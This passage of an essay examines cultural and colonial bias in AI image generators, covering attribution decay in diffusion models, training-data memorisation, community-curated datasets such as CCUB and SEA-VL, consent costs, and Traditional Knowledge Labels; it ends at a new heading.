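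Sora's valley may therefore resemble an old painting for reasons that have little to do with New Zealand. The sepia portrait fits the pattern less well, since photographs were not the main style for the nineteenth century. But a decade such as "1860s" may suggest photography more strongly than a century does, as "1910s" did. The comparison is indirect because none of these models is Sora. The classifier was also right for only 89% of the artworks in its own validation set.

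The tendency probably comes from training data too, since most surviving eighteenth-century images are paintings and engravings. It challenges the specifically colonial part of Hellmann's explanation. Because it concerns only style, it cannot explain why the gardens and pā are missing. The colonial archive is a plausible cause of their absence, but so are modern tourist photographs of New Zealand, many of which show mountains and forest with nobody in them.

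The golden light may have an even simpler cause. People would probably rate a picture of an empty valley at sunset highly, and developers commonly tune generators towards highly rated pictures. LAION selected some of its training pictures in a similar way.

Prompt rewriting is another possible explanation. Urman and colleagues note that users of the commercial systems' web interfaces usually can't see the rewritten version of a request. If Sora rewrote prompts as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image do, a language model would have supplied almost all of the content for a request as short as "New Zealand in the 1700s", and it could have added the valley. It would have learned from colonial as well as modern writing, so the bias could still have colonial origins, but they would be in texts rather than pictures.

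Restrictions on violent or political content could also make colonisation look peaceful. In Urman and colleagues' tests, DALL-E 3 refused 152 of 8,960 prompts even after repeated attempts, and GPT-Image refused 105. Both disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, while Google's Imagen blocked no prompts. Refusals were rare, and refusing a prompt is different from producing a peaceful picture, but the results show that a system's rules can affect which parts of a country's history it will depict.

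### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Hellmann suggests adding pictures of resistance and archives that Māori curate, as long as Māori control their use. This would help if the training pictures are the problem, but probably much less if a language model is writing the clichés into the prompt. Filters are riskier, because they could also remove truthful pictures of colonial violence.

Hellmann thinks AI literacy may be the most promising remedy, and points out that some people already use AI to show history from a Māori perspective. I am less optimistic, because someone who has never heard of a pā will not ask for one, and when De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić explicitly asked for another style, they often did not get it.

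A researcher could easily test some of the rival explanations on a current generator by adding "Norway in the 1700s" and "a Scot in the 1860s" to Hellmann's prompts. Cartes de visite were fashionable in Britain too, so if the Scot also appears in a sepia studio portrait, the format comes from the period. If the Norwegian valley has farms and the New Zealand one is still empty, the colonial reading becomes much stronger. An API that returns the rewritten prompts would show how much the language model added.

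Even then, nobody would know which training pictures were responsible. To find out, researchers would have to train a model without the colonial pictures and see whether its images of the valley show gardens, which is impossible without access to the training set.

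## The MIT removal experiment: can an image be traced to its sources?

Outsiders cannot retrain Sora without its colonial portraits, but researchers can run that kind of test on smaller models. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used such models to test whether a generated picture would have looked different if one item had been missing from the training data. If not, they argue, that item was not responsible for the picture.

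The obvious way to measure a training item's influence on a generated image is to retrain the model without that item, start from the same random noise and prompt, and compare the two images. But testing each artist in a collection of 744 would require training 744 extra models, and each can take days or weeks. Most earlier researchers therefore estimated an item's influence without removing it.

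### An ensemble with removable parts

Dai and Gifford avoided the retraining by building each generator as an ensemble of separately trained diffusion models. At every step, each model predicts the noise in the image, and the ensemble averages the predictions. They trained a different subset of the models on each artist's works. Switching off the models trained on an artist's work therefore removes that artist's influence completely.

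Suppose there are six artists and four components, and each artist's pictures go to two of them:

| Artist | Components that see the pictures | Still active after A's removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | None |
| B | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

To remove A, the researchers switch off components 1 and 2. The other two were trained without A's pictures, and their combined training data includes all five remaining artists. If the four components predict noise of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 for a pixel, the full ensemble uses the average of all four, 0.45, and the version without A uses the average of the last two, 0.6.

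Four components are enough for six artists because there are six ways to choose two components from four. The number of combinations grows very fast, and 24 components allow about 2.7 million. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the ensemble for the 744 artists had 24 components.

The method works less well for removing groups. Removing A and F together would switch off all four components. Removing A and B would leave only component 4, which was not trained on D's pictures, so D would be removed as well. To remove a group without these side effects, the researchers have to treat it as a single unit when they first divide the data.

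### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The collections contain handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of objects and animals, pictures of celebrities, faces in artworks, and art in general. For 16 ensembles they removed one image at a time, for six they removed every picture of one person, and for two they removed every work by one artist.

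The researchers generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble, removed each unit in turn and recorded the largest change to each picture. They called this change the counterfactual radius and measured it in pixels and with CLIP vectors. The radius shrank as the training set grew, a trend they named attribution decay. The trend roughly follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in the data divides the radius by about the same factor. The fit was closer for pixels (R² = 0.85) than for CLIP vectors (R² = 0.59).

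The first figure in the paper shows a generated picture next to the 744 versions that result from removing each artist in turn. The training set was one of the smaller ones, with 1,336 pictures, or fewer than two per artist, and removing a single artist could still change the output. One picture from a model trained on a set of this size most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed it considerably. A picture generated by an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left it almost unchanged.

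Resemblance is therefore a poor guide to a picture's sources. To estimate how often it misleads, Dai and Gifford removed the closest match from the training set and checked whether the regenerated picture still resembled that match most. They corrected for chance by also removing random items. For example, if the picture still resembles the same match most in 72 of 100 cases after that match is removed, and in 90 of 100 after a random item is removed, the estimated error rate is 72/90, or 80%. The error rate rose with the size of the training set. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, an analysis by the photo-licensing specialist Paul Melcher, reports that it approached 100%.

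The decay does not seem to be a side effect of using ensembles. Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, and single images again mattered less in the larger set. The same happened in ensembles that respond to text prompts. In another test, they divided the digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, so that each removal took about 1% of the data whatever the total. The radius still shrank as the total grew. They suspect the cause is redundancy, since a large collection repeats the same features many times.

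### How far the result reaches

Commercial generators learn from up to roughly a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as the largest set in the experiment. A plausible extrapolation in the 2024 version suggests that with 100 million images, even the largest change would be barely perceptible, but this goes far beyond the data. The study also covers only diffusion models and tested text prompts only on pictures of celebrities.

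For heritage, the experiment's choice of subjects is probably a bigger limitation than its scale. If attribution decay comes from redundancy, it should be weaker for things that few people have photographed. Suppose a training set of a billion images has 40 pictures of one ceremony, all taken by the same visitor. A model trained without those pictures might well produce something different when asked for the ceremony by name. Nobody has tested this, and an average over faces and digits would not reveal it.

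Famous objects pose the opposite problem. Melcher points out that the method removes a file, but the work it shows can survive in other reproductions. Removing one museum's photographs of a Benin bronze would leave the pictures by tourists, newspapers and other museums. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai similarly told Yavuz (2026) that a model trained without any of David Hockney's paintings might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and other indirect traces.

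### Pictures that models memorise

A few generated images are easy to trace because they are near-copies of a training image. Researchers call this memorisation. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, they suspected a copy and compared it with the original. They found 107 memorised images, most of which had at least 100 duplicates in the training data.

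Rare images can also be extracted from a model. In Google's first Imagen model, Carlini and colleagues tried to extract the 500 training images least like the rest and succeeded with three, none of which had a duplicate. The same approach extracted none of the 10,000 most unusual training images from Stable Diffusion. Imagen was the larger model and had trained for longer on less data.

These generators are now old, but Dai and Gifford still cite a rate of about one near-copy per million generated images for models trained on about a billion images. A model might memorise a museum's official photograph of a famous mask if shops and news sites had copied it. Its output would not include the museum's licence or its request not to reproduce the picture. About 35% of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit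 free use.

Developers often remove duplicates to reduce memorisation. Dai and Gifford suggest that this could also make other outputs easier to trace, since it reduces redundancy.

### Removing a whole tradition

A community usually wants to know what its heritage as a whole contributed, and the main experiment does not measure that. The test with 96 groups comes closest, but its groups were random. Removing a random 1% of handwritten digits leaves plenty of examples of every digit, whereas removing a tradition's images would be more like removing all the sevens.

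In 2024, Dai and Gifford removed every example of one digit or one type of clothing from the training data. The models then generally produced that class less often, whether the researchers switched off components or retrained from scratch. Pullovers were an exception, probably because the program that sorted the results confused them with shirts and dresses.

Art provides further evidence. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and related material. They checked 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found no paintings, though about 70 contained other art, such as sculptures and logos. They then used an existing technique to transfer painters' styles to new pictures. On a scale of similarity to the painter's real works, the results scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22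 with their model. The missing paintings may not be the only cause of this gap, because Stable Diffusion was also trained on far more images, about 600 million, and processed text differently.

However, the model could later learn a style from very few examples. After extra training on 9 to 50 paintings by an artist, it scored 0.34, while Stable Diffusion scored 0.22 when given only the artist's name. So even if a community kept all its textiles out of a large dataset, someone could still teach a model the patterns from a few dozen photographs. The same result is encouraging for anyone trying to correct a model, because a few examples may be enough.

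The clearest example of removing a source to correct a model comes from medicine. In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion additional training on skin images from ten hospitals. In the images it generated, signs of melanoma were correlated with the patient's apparent sex (0.21, when it should be near zero). Their method traced this correlation mainly to one hospital, many of whose images showed body hair. The hair was more common in male patients, and its dark colour resembled a sign of melanoma. When the researchers trained the model without that hospital's images, the correlation almost disappeared.

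They could do this because they knew which hospital had supplied each image. A developer who wanted to know how colonial studio portraits affect pictures of Māori people would need similar records. The developer would also have to remove the portraits as a group, because removing them one at a time would probably show no effect.

### Crediting a picture or a collection

Some proposals for paying artists depend on tracing each output. *EKILA* (2023), for instance, describes a system that finds training images visually related to a generated picture, divides the credit among them and pays royalties. When a model has trained on a large dataset, attribution decay makes such payments hard to justify causally. A weaving community might receive money for a picture that would have looked the same without its textiles, or nothing for one that its textiles helped shape.

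A community may have contributed to a model even if removing its pictures changes nothing. Suppose two communities supply similar pictures of weaving, and either set alone would raise a model's quality score from 0 to 10. With both sets, the score is still 10. A test that removes one set at a time therefore gives both communities zero credit, although the score would fall to 0 if both sets were removed. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the improvement each contributor brings over every order in which the contributors could join. Here each community adds 10 points if it joins first and none if it joins second, so each gets 5.

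In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 258 Post-Impressionist artists contributed to a model's performance. They then used these estimates to predict the quality of models trained on half of the artists. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.61 when they estimated credit with approximate Shapley values and 0.04 when they did so by removing one artist at a time. The Shapley values assign credit for the whole model's performance, so they do not conflict with the finding that single pictures are untraceable.

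They do depend on what counts as quality. Lin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used an aesthetic scoring model from LAION. Lu and colleagues' method gave most credit to artists with warm-toned, atmospheric works. A payment scheme based on such a score could reward communities for picturesque images.

Another option is to mark the training images in advance. *ProMark* (Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, 2024) embeds hidden watermarks that identify an artist, style or motif, and trains the model to reproduce the watermarks in its output. But someone first has to decide which motif belongs to whom, which is a question of provenance.

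Tracing an output to its sources is a different task from recording what goes into a training set. A developer can record how many pictures of Cameroon a dataset has, who took them and on what terms, even if no generated picture depends on any one of them. That record is enough to measure coverage and to pay a community for the use of its pictures in training. Consent, which schemes such as Traditional Knowledge Labels try to express, doesn't depend on tracing either, because a community can object to the use of a sacred image whether or not it changes any output.

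Because of attribution decay, however, changing a collection may have less effect on a model's pictures. If removing one museum's photographs has no visible effect, adding them may have little effect either, unless they show something the rest of the collection lacks.

It could also give companies a reason to collect more images. Dai told Yavuz that for anyone who regards training on other people's work as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz adds that a company could still be liable for the training itself. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, quoted in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), expects courts to need other ways to assess copying. Melcher concludes that any useful record has to exist before training, because nobody, including the developer, can recover the information from the finished model.

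## CCUB and SEA-VL: image sets collected with the people they depict

Records of origin are easiest to keep when someone collects pictures for a particular purpose. Several projects have asked people from a country or region to take or choose pictures that represent it. Their collections are tiny compared with a web scrape, but developers can use them for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small dataset after it has learned from a large one.

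### CCUB: about 150 pictures per country

Zhixuan Liu, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, began one of the first such projects in November 2022, a few months after the release of Stable Diffusion. Liu is Chinese, her adviser is Korean and a close colleague is Nigerian. She told Yale Scientific's *Inclusive Images* that the model's pictures of all three cultures had a "Westernized cultural bias".

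Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) created the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), which they describe in *SCoFT*. For each country, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures, both traditional and modern, in nine categories such as food, clothing and religion. The set has 189 pictures for China, 162 for Korea, 148 for India, 140 for Nigeria, 134 for Mexico and 151 for the US.

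CCUB is a limited test of provenance because contributors could send links from a Google search as well as their own photographs. The team published the links and captions and stated that it does not own the copyright. For a picture found through a search, the team knows who chose it but not necessarily who took it or whether anyone agreed to its use. LAION-5B was also a list of links with captions. The main difference is that CCUB's pictures were chosen and described by people who knew the country shown.

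### Training a model against its own stereotypes

Liu and colleagues used these pictures to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a method called Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning (SCoFT). They trained a small set of additional weights for each country and left the original model unchanged. For a photograph of a street in Seoul, the method works roughly like this:

1. A program estimates how far away each part of the scene is.
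2. The original model draws five pictures with the same layout, using a plain machine-written caption followed by "in Korea". These show what the model associates with Korea.
3. The model in training receives a noisy version of the photograph with the contributor's caption, and removes the noise.
4. A program measures how much the result resembles the photograph and how much it resembles the original model's pictures.

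Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

max(d⁺ − λd⁻ + m, 0)

Here d⁺ is the distance from the new picture to the contributor's photograph, d⁻ is its distance to one of the original model's pictures, λ sets how much the second distance counts, and m is a margin. Suppose λ is 1 and m is 0.2. If d⁺ is 0.5 and d⁻ is 0.4, the result is 0.3, and training adjusts the model's weights. If d⁺ is 0.3 and d⁻ is 0.6, the sum is negative, so the result is 0 and this part of the training leaves the weights unchanged. Because the original model's pictures have the same layout as the photograph, most of the remaining difference should be in details such as shop signs, roofs and clothes.

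A model trained on so few pictures can easily learn to copy them. A contributor who offers a family photograph as an example of Nigerian clothing may not want a generator to reproduce it. To reduce copying, the team added a penalty that keeps the model's response to a contributor's detailed caption close to its response to a plain one. The penalty helped only somewhat. On one measure, the average similarity between generated pictures and training pictures fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

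Training ran for 3,000 steps with one picture per step, so it used each of a country's pictures about 20 times. It took around two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. If someone had added 150 pictures to LAION-5B instead, they would have made up about one in every 39 million images. Fine-tuning therefore gives a small community collection far more influence than it would have in a web-scale dataset, where attribution decay would probably make it invisible.

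### What the raters preferred

The team asked 51 people with at least five years' experience of one of the five countries to rank pictures of that country. Each set had four pictures, made from the same prompt and random noise by the original model and three fine-tuned versions. This table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst:

| Version | Represents the culture | Avoids stereotypes | Avoids offence |
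|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned on CCUB, with the copying penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| The same, also compared with CCUB photographs | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| The same, also contrasted with the original model's pictures | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

The original model ranked last in all five countries. Basic fine-tuning on the contributors' pictures improved the average rank for cultural representation by 0.51. The two further techniques used the same pictures and improved it by another 0.72, so more than half of the gain came from how the team used the pictures.

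The Indian raters may have been an exception. One statistical method for combining their answers ranked the version without the final contrast first, but another gave a result that matched the other four countries. Liu and colleagues warn that the first method is designed to find a single consensus, so it can treat a few well-informed minority answers as random.

The original model had the highest average CLIP score (0.813), although the raters liked its pictures least. The version they liked best scored 0.799. This is further evidence against using the CLIP score to judge how well a picture represents a culture.

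The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on pictures chosen by outsiders, so we can't tell how much the contributors' knowledge mattered. Liu and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning tended to make the scenes look more modern, but an outsider told to find recent photographs of Lagos might have achieved some of that too. A better test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on 150 pictures chosen by Nigerians and another on 150 pictures from Re-LAION with "Nigeria" in the caption, and have Nigerian raters compare the two. It should also use a newer model, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022.

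### SEA-VL: three ways to collect pictures

SEA-VL covers the 11 countries of Southeast Asia, which have about 685 million people. In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of obtaining culturally relevant pictures for the dataset.

Volunteers contributed their own photographs to the crowdsourced part of SEA-VL. They had to hide faces and number plates, say where they had taken each picture, and caption it in English and in their native language. At least two validators then checked each submission.

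For crawling, the team searched pictures from LAION and COYO, another dataset of web images. About 40% of the links no longer worked, which left 1.28 billion pictures. A program compared each with pictures from two existing test sets about Southeast Asia and kept the closest matches, about one in 750. Removing near-duplicates left 1.27 million.

For generation, they gave four image models the names of local dishes, World Heritage sites and traditions.

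| | Crowdsourced | Crawled | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 8,018 accepted | About 1.27 million | None published |
| Collection time | 85 days | 4 days | Not compared |
| Cultural relevance | At least 89% | About 85% | Below 1.5 out of 3 for correctness |
| Caption quality (out of 3) | 2.94 | 2.42 | Not compared |

Elsewhere in the paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues put the number of crawled pictures at about 495,000. Even with that figure, crawling produced over 1,000 times as many pictures per day as crowdsourcing.

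The difference in relevance is probably larger than four points. The 85% comes from trials on three datasets, but only one of them, COYO, also supplied images for the final set, and its rate was closer to 80%. If that rate holds for all 1.27 million images, about 250,000 are irrelevant, more than 30 times the number in the crowdsourced collection. The two relevance figures also come from different rating scales.

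The generated pictures scored poorly for correctness, on a scale where 1 means irrelevant and 2 means somewhat correct. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the best model, scored 1.42 for food and 1.38 for traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3. Only one person rated each category, and newer models may well do better. Cahyawijaya and colleagues left the generated pictures out of the dataset and advised others not to use such pictures for underrepresented cultures.

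The SEA-VL researchers recommend crawling for large training sets and crowdsourcing for smaller, high-quality ones such as test sets. This makes sense if the aim is to get many relevant pictures quickly, but their comparison does not count consent as a benefit. The crowdsourced photographs have a known owner and place, whereas the crawled ones have the same gaps in their records as the datasets they came from. The study shows which method collects pictures faster, but it cannot show which leads to fairer depictions because the team did not train an image generator on either collection.

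### What counts as Southeast Asian

The crawling experiment also shows one way developers respond to missing records. Cahyawijaya and colleagues first tried to select pictures by web address and by the location stored in the image file, but found these methods unreliable. They then selected pictures that looked similar enough to a set of reference pictures. This method would probably exclude a photograph of a Jakarta office that looks like an office anywhere.

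The crowdsourcing rules had a similar effect. Validators could accept rambutan-flavoured sweets, local noodle brands and mosques with regional architecture, but had to reject homes and hotels that could be anywhere in the world, as well as harmful stereotypes such as school gang fights. These rules suit a dataset meant to teach a model the names of distinctive things, but a generator that learned about Southeast Asia only from such pictures would get few examples of the ordinary life that looks much the same elsewhere. Community collection can therefore reproduce a mild form of the exoticising pattern, even though the pictures are accurate.

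The team asked four models to describe pictures from two test sets, with and without being told the country. Telling the models the country made their descriptions more correct in four of the eight comparisons and less correct in the other four. These were fairly small models from 2024, but the result suggests that adding a country to an image's record does not guarantee a better machine-written caption. The contributors' own captions were better and also came in local languages, in which most of the models performed poorly.

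### What consent and payment cost

SEA-VL avoided the need for consent from most people in its pictures by hiding their faces. Sony AI instead asked for consent when it made the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which developers use to test whether vision systems work equally well for different people. Sony AI published unusually detailed information about what consent and payment involve, although FHIBE is not about heritage. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that FHIBE has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people, with 44.7% of the pictures from Africa.

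Everyone in the pictures signed a consent form except bystanders, whom the team removed. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that when someone withdraws, Sony deletes their pictures, publishes a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one. Withdrawal does not affect software or publications others have already produced. The terms forbid using FHIBE to train models, except for work on detecting or reducing bias.

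Sony paid data companies about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and spent around $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It excluded 6,868 pictures for poor quality or failure to meet the specifications, 5,855 for problems with the consent or copyright forms, and 3,848 because the person who sent them might not have been the person shown. The total of about $758,500 comes to about $74 per published picture, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

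Pictures without people are much cheaper. Xiang and colleagues cite a cost of $1.08 per picture for GeoDE, the collection of everyday objects that Google used in its tests, again without researchers' time. The two prices per collected picture give a rough idea of what consented collection would cost at different sizes:

| Number of pictures | At GeoDE's price ($1.08) | At FHIBE's price ($10.75) |
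|---|---|---|
| 150 (about one CCUB country) | $162 | $1,613 |
| 10,000 | $10,800 | $107,500 |
| 100 million | $108 million | $1.08 billion |

A museum could therefore afford a fine-tuning set, but a full training set would require the budget of a large company or a government. These figures exclude FHIBE's fixed costs, and heritage photographs might cost more because someone has to find out who has the right to give permission.

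The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage, and the data companies offered more for groups that were hard to recruit. Xiang and colleagues suspect that these payments encouraged some people to submit pictures of others as their own. From a further check of 400 participants, they estimated that about 3.5% of the remaining participants were suspicious, and they removed the ones they had found. Provenance records have to be true to be useful, and checking them adds to the cost of collecting images.

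Some of Sony's precautions would not suit a heritage collection. Participants had to pass a short English test, which would exclude many of the elders who know most about a ceremony. Sony told the data companies to avoid landmarks and trademarks to reduce the risk of copyright and similar claims, but landmarks are a large part of what a heritage collection should contain. Each participant could agree only to the use of their own picture, whereas a ritual or a pattern may belong to a whole community.

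Pictures collected with consent also tend to be less varied. On the Vendi score, a measure of variety, FHIBE scored 69.6. Two other consented datasets scored 28.7 and 41.9, while three web-based ones scored between 86 and 151. People in FHIBE usually stand close to the camera and near the middle of the picture.

### Newer projects in India, Indonesia and Africa

The closest South Asian successor to CCUB is Beyond Bias, a project of the company Gooey.AI and the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, in India. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) reports that more than 200 people took part in nine workshops, where they made datasets and used them to fine-tune Flux, a newer image model. For prompts about Mughal miniatures, existing systems tended to produce symmetrical palaces and decorative clothing, which participants found generic. With their own tools, participants made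 miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. At a workshop in London, participants could choose whether to share their datasets publicly for training future models.

These examples show that a community may want to use a tradition in new ways rather than have a model copy its past accurately. But Prasad and colleagues report workshop observations without a blind comparison like CCUB's, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

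In Indonesia, two projects have fine-tuned models on ulos, the woven textiles of the Batak peoples of North Sumatra. *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles* (2026) used 88 motifs from archives, weavers and other sources, including 56 from the Toba Batak, 24 from the Karo and only 8 from the Simalungun. *Multimodal Conditioning of Fine-Tuned Stable Diffusion XL* (2026) started with 231 motifs from a digital weaving platform and added six from weavers and a museum. After removing poor-quality pictures, the researchers kept 125 and wrote captions that included each motif's cultural origin, which a web scrape would rarely preserve. Weavers who helped document these motifs did not necessarily agree to let a model produce new ones.

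In two other recent collections, as in CCUB, local people chose pictures taken by others. For *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026), five native Bengali speakers selected 1,152 pictures from sources such as news articles, Wikipedia and history books. They deliberately included politics, sport and films as well as traditional customs. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of questions about African cultures, directed its annotators to openly licensed pictures on the photo-sharing sites Flickr and Unsplash. The licences are known, but visitors may have taken many of the pictures, as in the earlier Flickr collection. Both sets test whether models understand pictures, so they provide no evidence about image generation.

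### Who represents a culture, and who gets paid

A few contributors cannot show everything in a country as large as India, and CCUB might have needed only five or six people to collect its 148 Indian pictures. Recruiting more people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. SEA-VL found volunteers mainly through social media, mailing lists and its organisers' contacts, and received 1,542 usable pictures for Singapore, which has 6 million people, but only 541 for Vietnam, which has 100 million, and 12 for Timor-Leste. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest having representatives in each country who can travel to rural areas, but this would cost considerably more.

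SEA-VL rewarded contributors with points towards co-authorship of the paper. They needed 200 points, which meant 100 accepted pictures from Indonesia or 50 from Laos. Those with fewer points were only acknowledged. This is fairer than using people's work without credit. A student may value co-authorship highly, but it offers little to a weaver or a street vendor. Unpaid collection also affects which parts of a culture the pictures show if only people with spare time and an interest in research contribute.

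*Culture-TRIP* (2025) describes collections such as CCUB as expensive and slow, and proposes adding cultural details to the user's prompt instead. This is cheaper, but OpenAI's prompt rewriting has shown that added details can introduce clichés. Fine-tuning on curated pictures is still used, for instance in *Fanar 2.0* (2026), an Arabic AI system whose developers tried more than 60 training configurations.

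More fundamentally, fine-tuning leaves the original model in place, so anyone who uses the ordinary version of Stable Diffusion still gets its old pictures of Nigeria. The version fine-tuned on CCUB also relies on everything the original learned from web pictures, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address the use of those pictures without consent. Participants in Beyond Bias often raised the same concern about building on commercial models with undisclosed training data. These projects show that a small, carefully chosen set can improve a model of largely unknown origin, but none of them trained a model only on consented pictures, so they leave open whether such a model would depict a culture better.

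## Traditional Knowledge Labels: consent and whether it survives copying

People who contribute to a collection like SEA-VL decide which pictures to share, but communities had no such choice about most of the material that museums and archives already hold. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) states that researchers and officials almost always documented Indigenous peoples without their consent. One American collector, Gustav Heye, alone acquired more than 500,000 photographs, which now belong to the Smithsonian's National Museum of the American Indian.

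Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels are an attempt to add the missing consent afterwards by letting a community state its conditions for material that somebody else holds.

### Why copyright rarely helps

Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, not to the people in it. It also expires, after which anyone may copy the picture. Copyright suits shared designs even less well, because it protects original works by identifiable authors. A weaving pattern that families have passed down for centuries usually has no single author and no date from which to count the copyright term.

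In March 1890 Jesse Walter Fewkes, an amateur anthropologist, made the earliest recordings of the Passamaquoddy Tribe, recording songs and stories on wax cylinders in Maine. The rights belonged first to Fewkes and then to Harvard University, and the Library of Congress catalogued the cylinders as the Fewkes recordings. The copyright, which the Passamaquoddy never held, has since expired.

Creative Commons licences are the standard way to share work openly on stated terms, but only a copyright holder can apply one. Creative Commons' *Sharing Indigenous Cultural Heritage Online* (2020) explains that the licences do not cover Indigenous rights and interests outside copyright.

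### How a museum gets a Label

The Labels come from Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation that, according to its own account, incorporated under the laws of the Navajo Nation in 2022. There are 20 TK Labels and 10 Biocultural Labels, which suit material such as plant samples and genetic data. Anderson and colleagues sort them into three kinds:

- Provenance Labels name the community with authority over the material.
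- Protocol Labels explain its rules for sharing, for example that the material is sacred, or suitable only for women or for one season.
- Permission Labels state which uses the community has approved.

Local Contexts (2023) recommends that communities start with four Labels. Communities use TK Attribution to correct the names of sources and custodians, TK Verified to confirm that they are satisfied with how the material appears, TK Non-Commercial to ask people not to profit from it, and TK Outreach to approve its use in teaching. Each community can rewrite a Label's text but not change its icon.

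A museum cannot choose a Label itself. The process runs through a website called the Local Contexts Hub:

1. The museum creates a project for the photograph. It can add a Notice straight away, for instance one stating that the attribution is incomplete.
2. It notifies the community through the Hub.
3. The community decides whether to add Labels, which ones and when. DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels* confirms that only community accounts can do this.
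4. The museum puts the project's identifier in the rights field of its catalogue record and displays the Labels.

The Labels inform people but do not bind them. According to Mukurtu, the heritage software from which the scheme grew, they are educational tags that leave existing copyright unchanged. At a launch event reported by Creative Commons, Local Contexts co-founder Jane Anderson presented this as partly an advantage, because several communities can label the same object differently without an outsider having to rule on which is right.

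Elders listened to the songs on the Passamaquoddy recordings and identified their content. They agreed to share more than 70% of the recordings for education, provided the records included Passamaquoddy names and nobody used the songs commercially. The Library of Congress changed its catalogue system to display the Tribe's Labels. Images and objects can go through the same process. In 2024, representatives of the Māori tribe Whakatōhea applied Labels to a cloak at the Fowler Museum in Los Angeles.

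Agreeing Labels with a community takes time. The Library of Congress began working with the Tribe in 2015, and building the relationship took several years, even though only 31 cylinders were involved. Notices are quicker because a museum can issue them alone. The Indianapolis Museum of Art at Newfields has added them to items in its African, South Pacific and Native American collections. One is a birdstone, a carving at least 1,500 years old, recorded as having no copyright in the United States and an incomplete attribution. A cautious developer could treat such a Notice as a reason to leave the picture out of a training set until a community has replied.

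The scheme is for Indigenous communities and local organisations, so it does not cover all non-Western heritage. It is not obvious, for example, who would label a photograph of the pyramids.

### CARE and the Kaitiakitanga licence

The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set a broader standard: Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. While LAION-5B was online, it met the FAIR standard quite well because anyone could find and reuse it, but the communities whose heritage it included had no authority over it.

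CARE sets out values but no procedures, so a museum can endorse it without changing any records. Anderson and colleagues present Labels and Notices, used with Creative Commons licences, as a way to put CARE into practice.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that also develops language technology, wrote its own licence instead. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and under the *Kaitiakitanga License* Te Hiku Media is the guardian of all data that people share with it. In the licence, which it calls a work in progress, Te Hiku Media argues that colonisation left many Māori without the resources to benefit from public goods, so simply opening up their data would allow them to be "colonised digitally". In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023), it says that it prioritises requests from Indigenous communities and those who help them revive their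 languages.

The licence covers language data and software, not pictures, and Te Hiku can set its terms because it holds the data. A community whose photographs are in a museum overseas has nothing to license, but it can still ask for a Label.

### One labelled photograph in a web scrape

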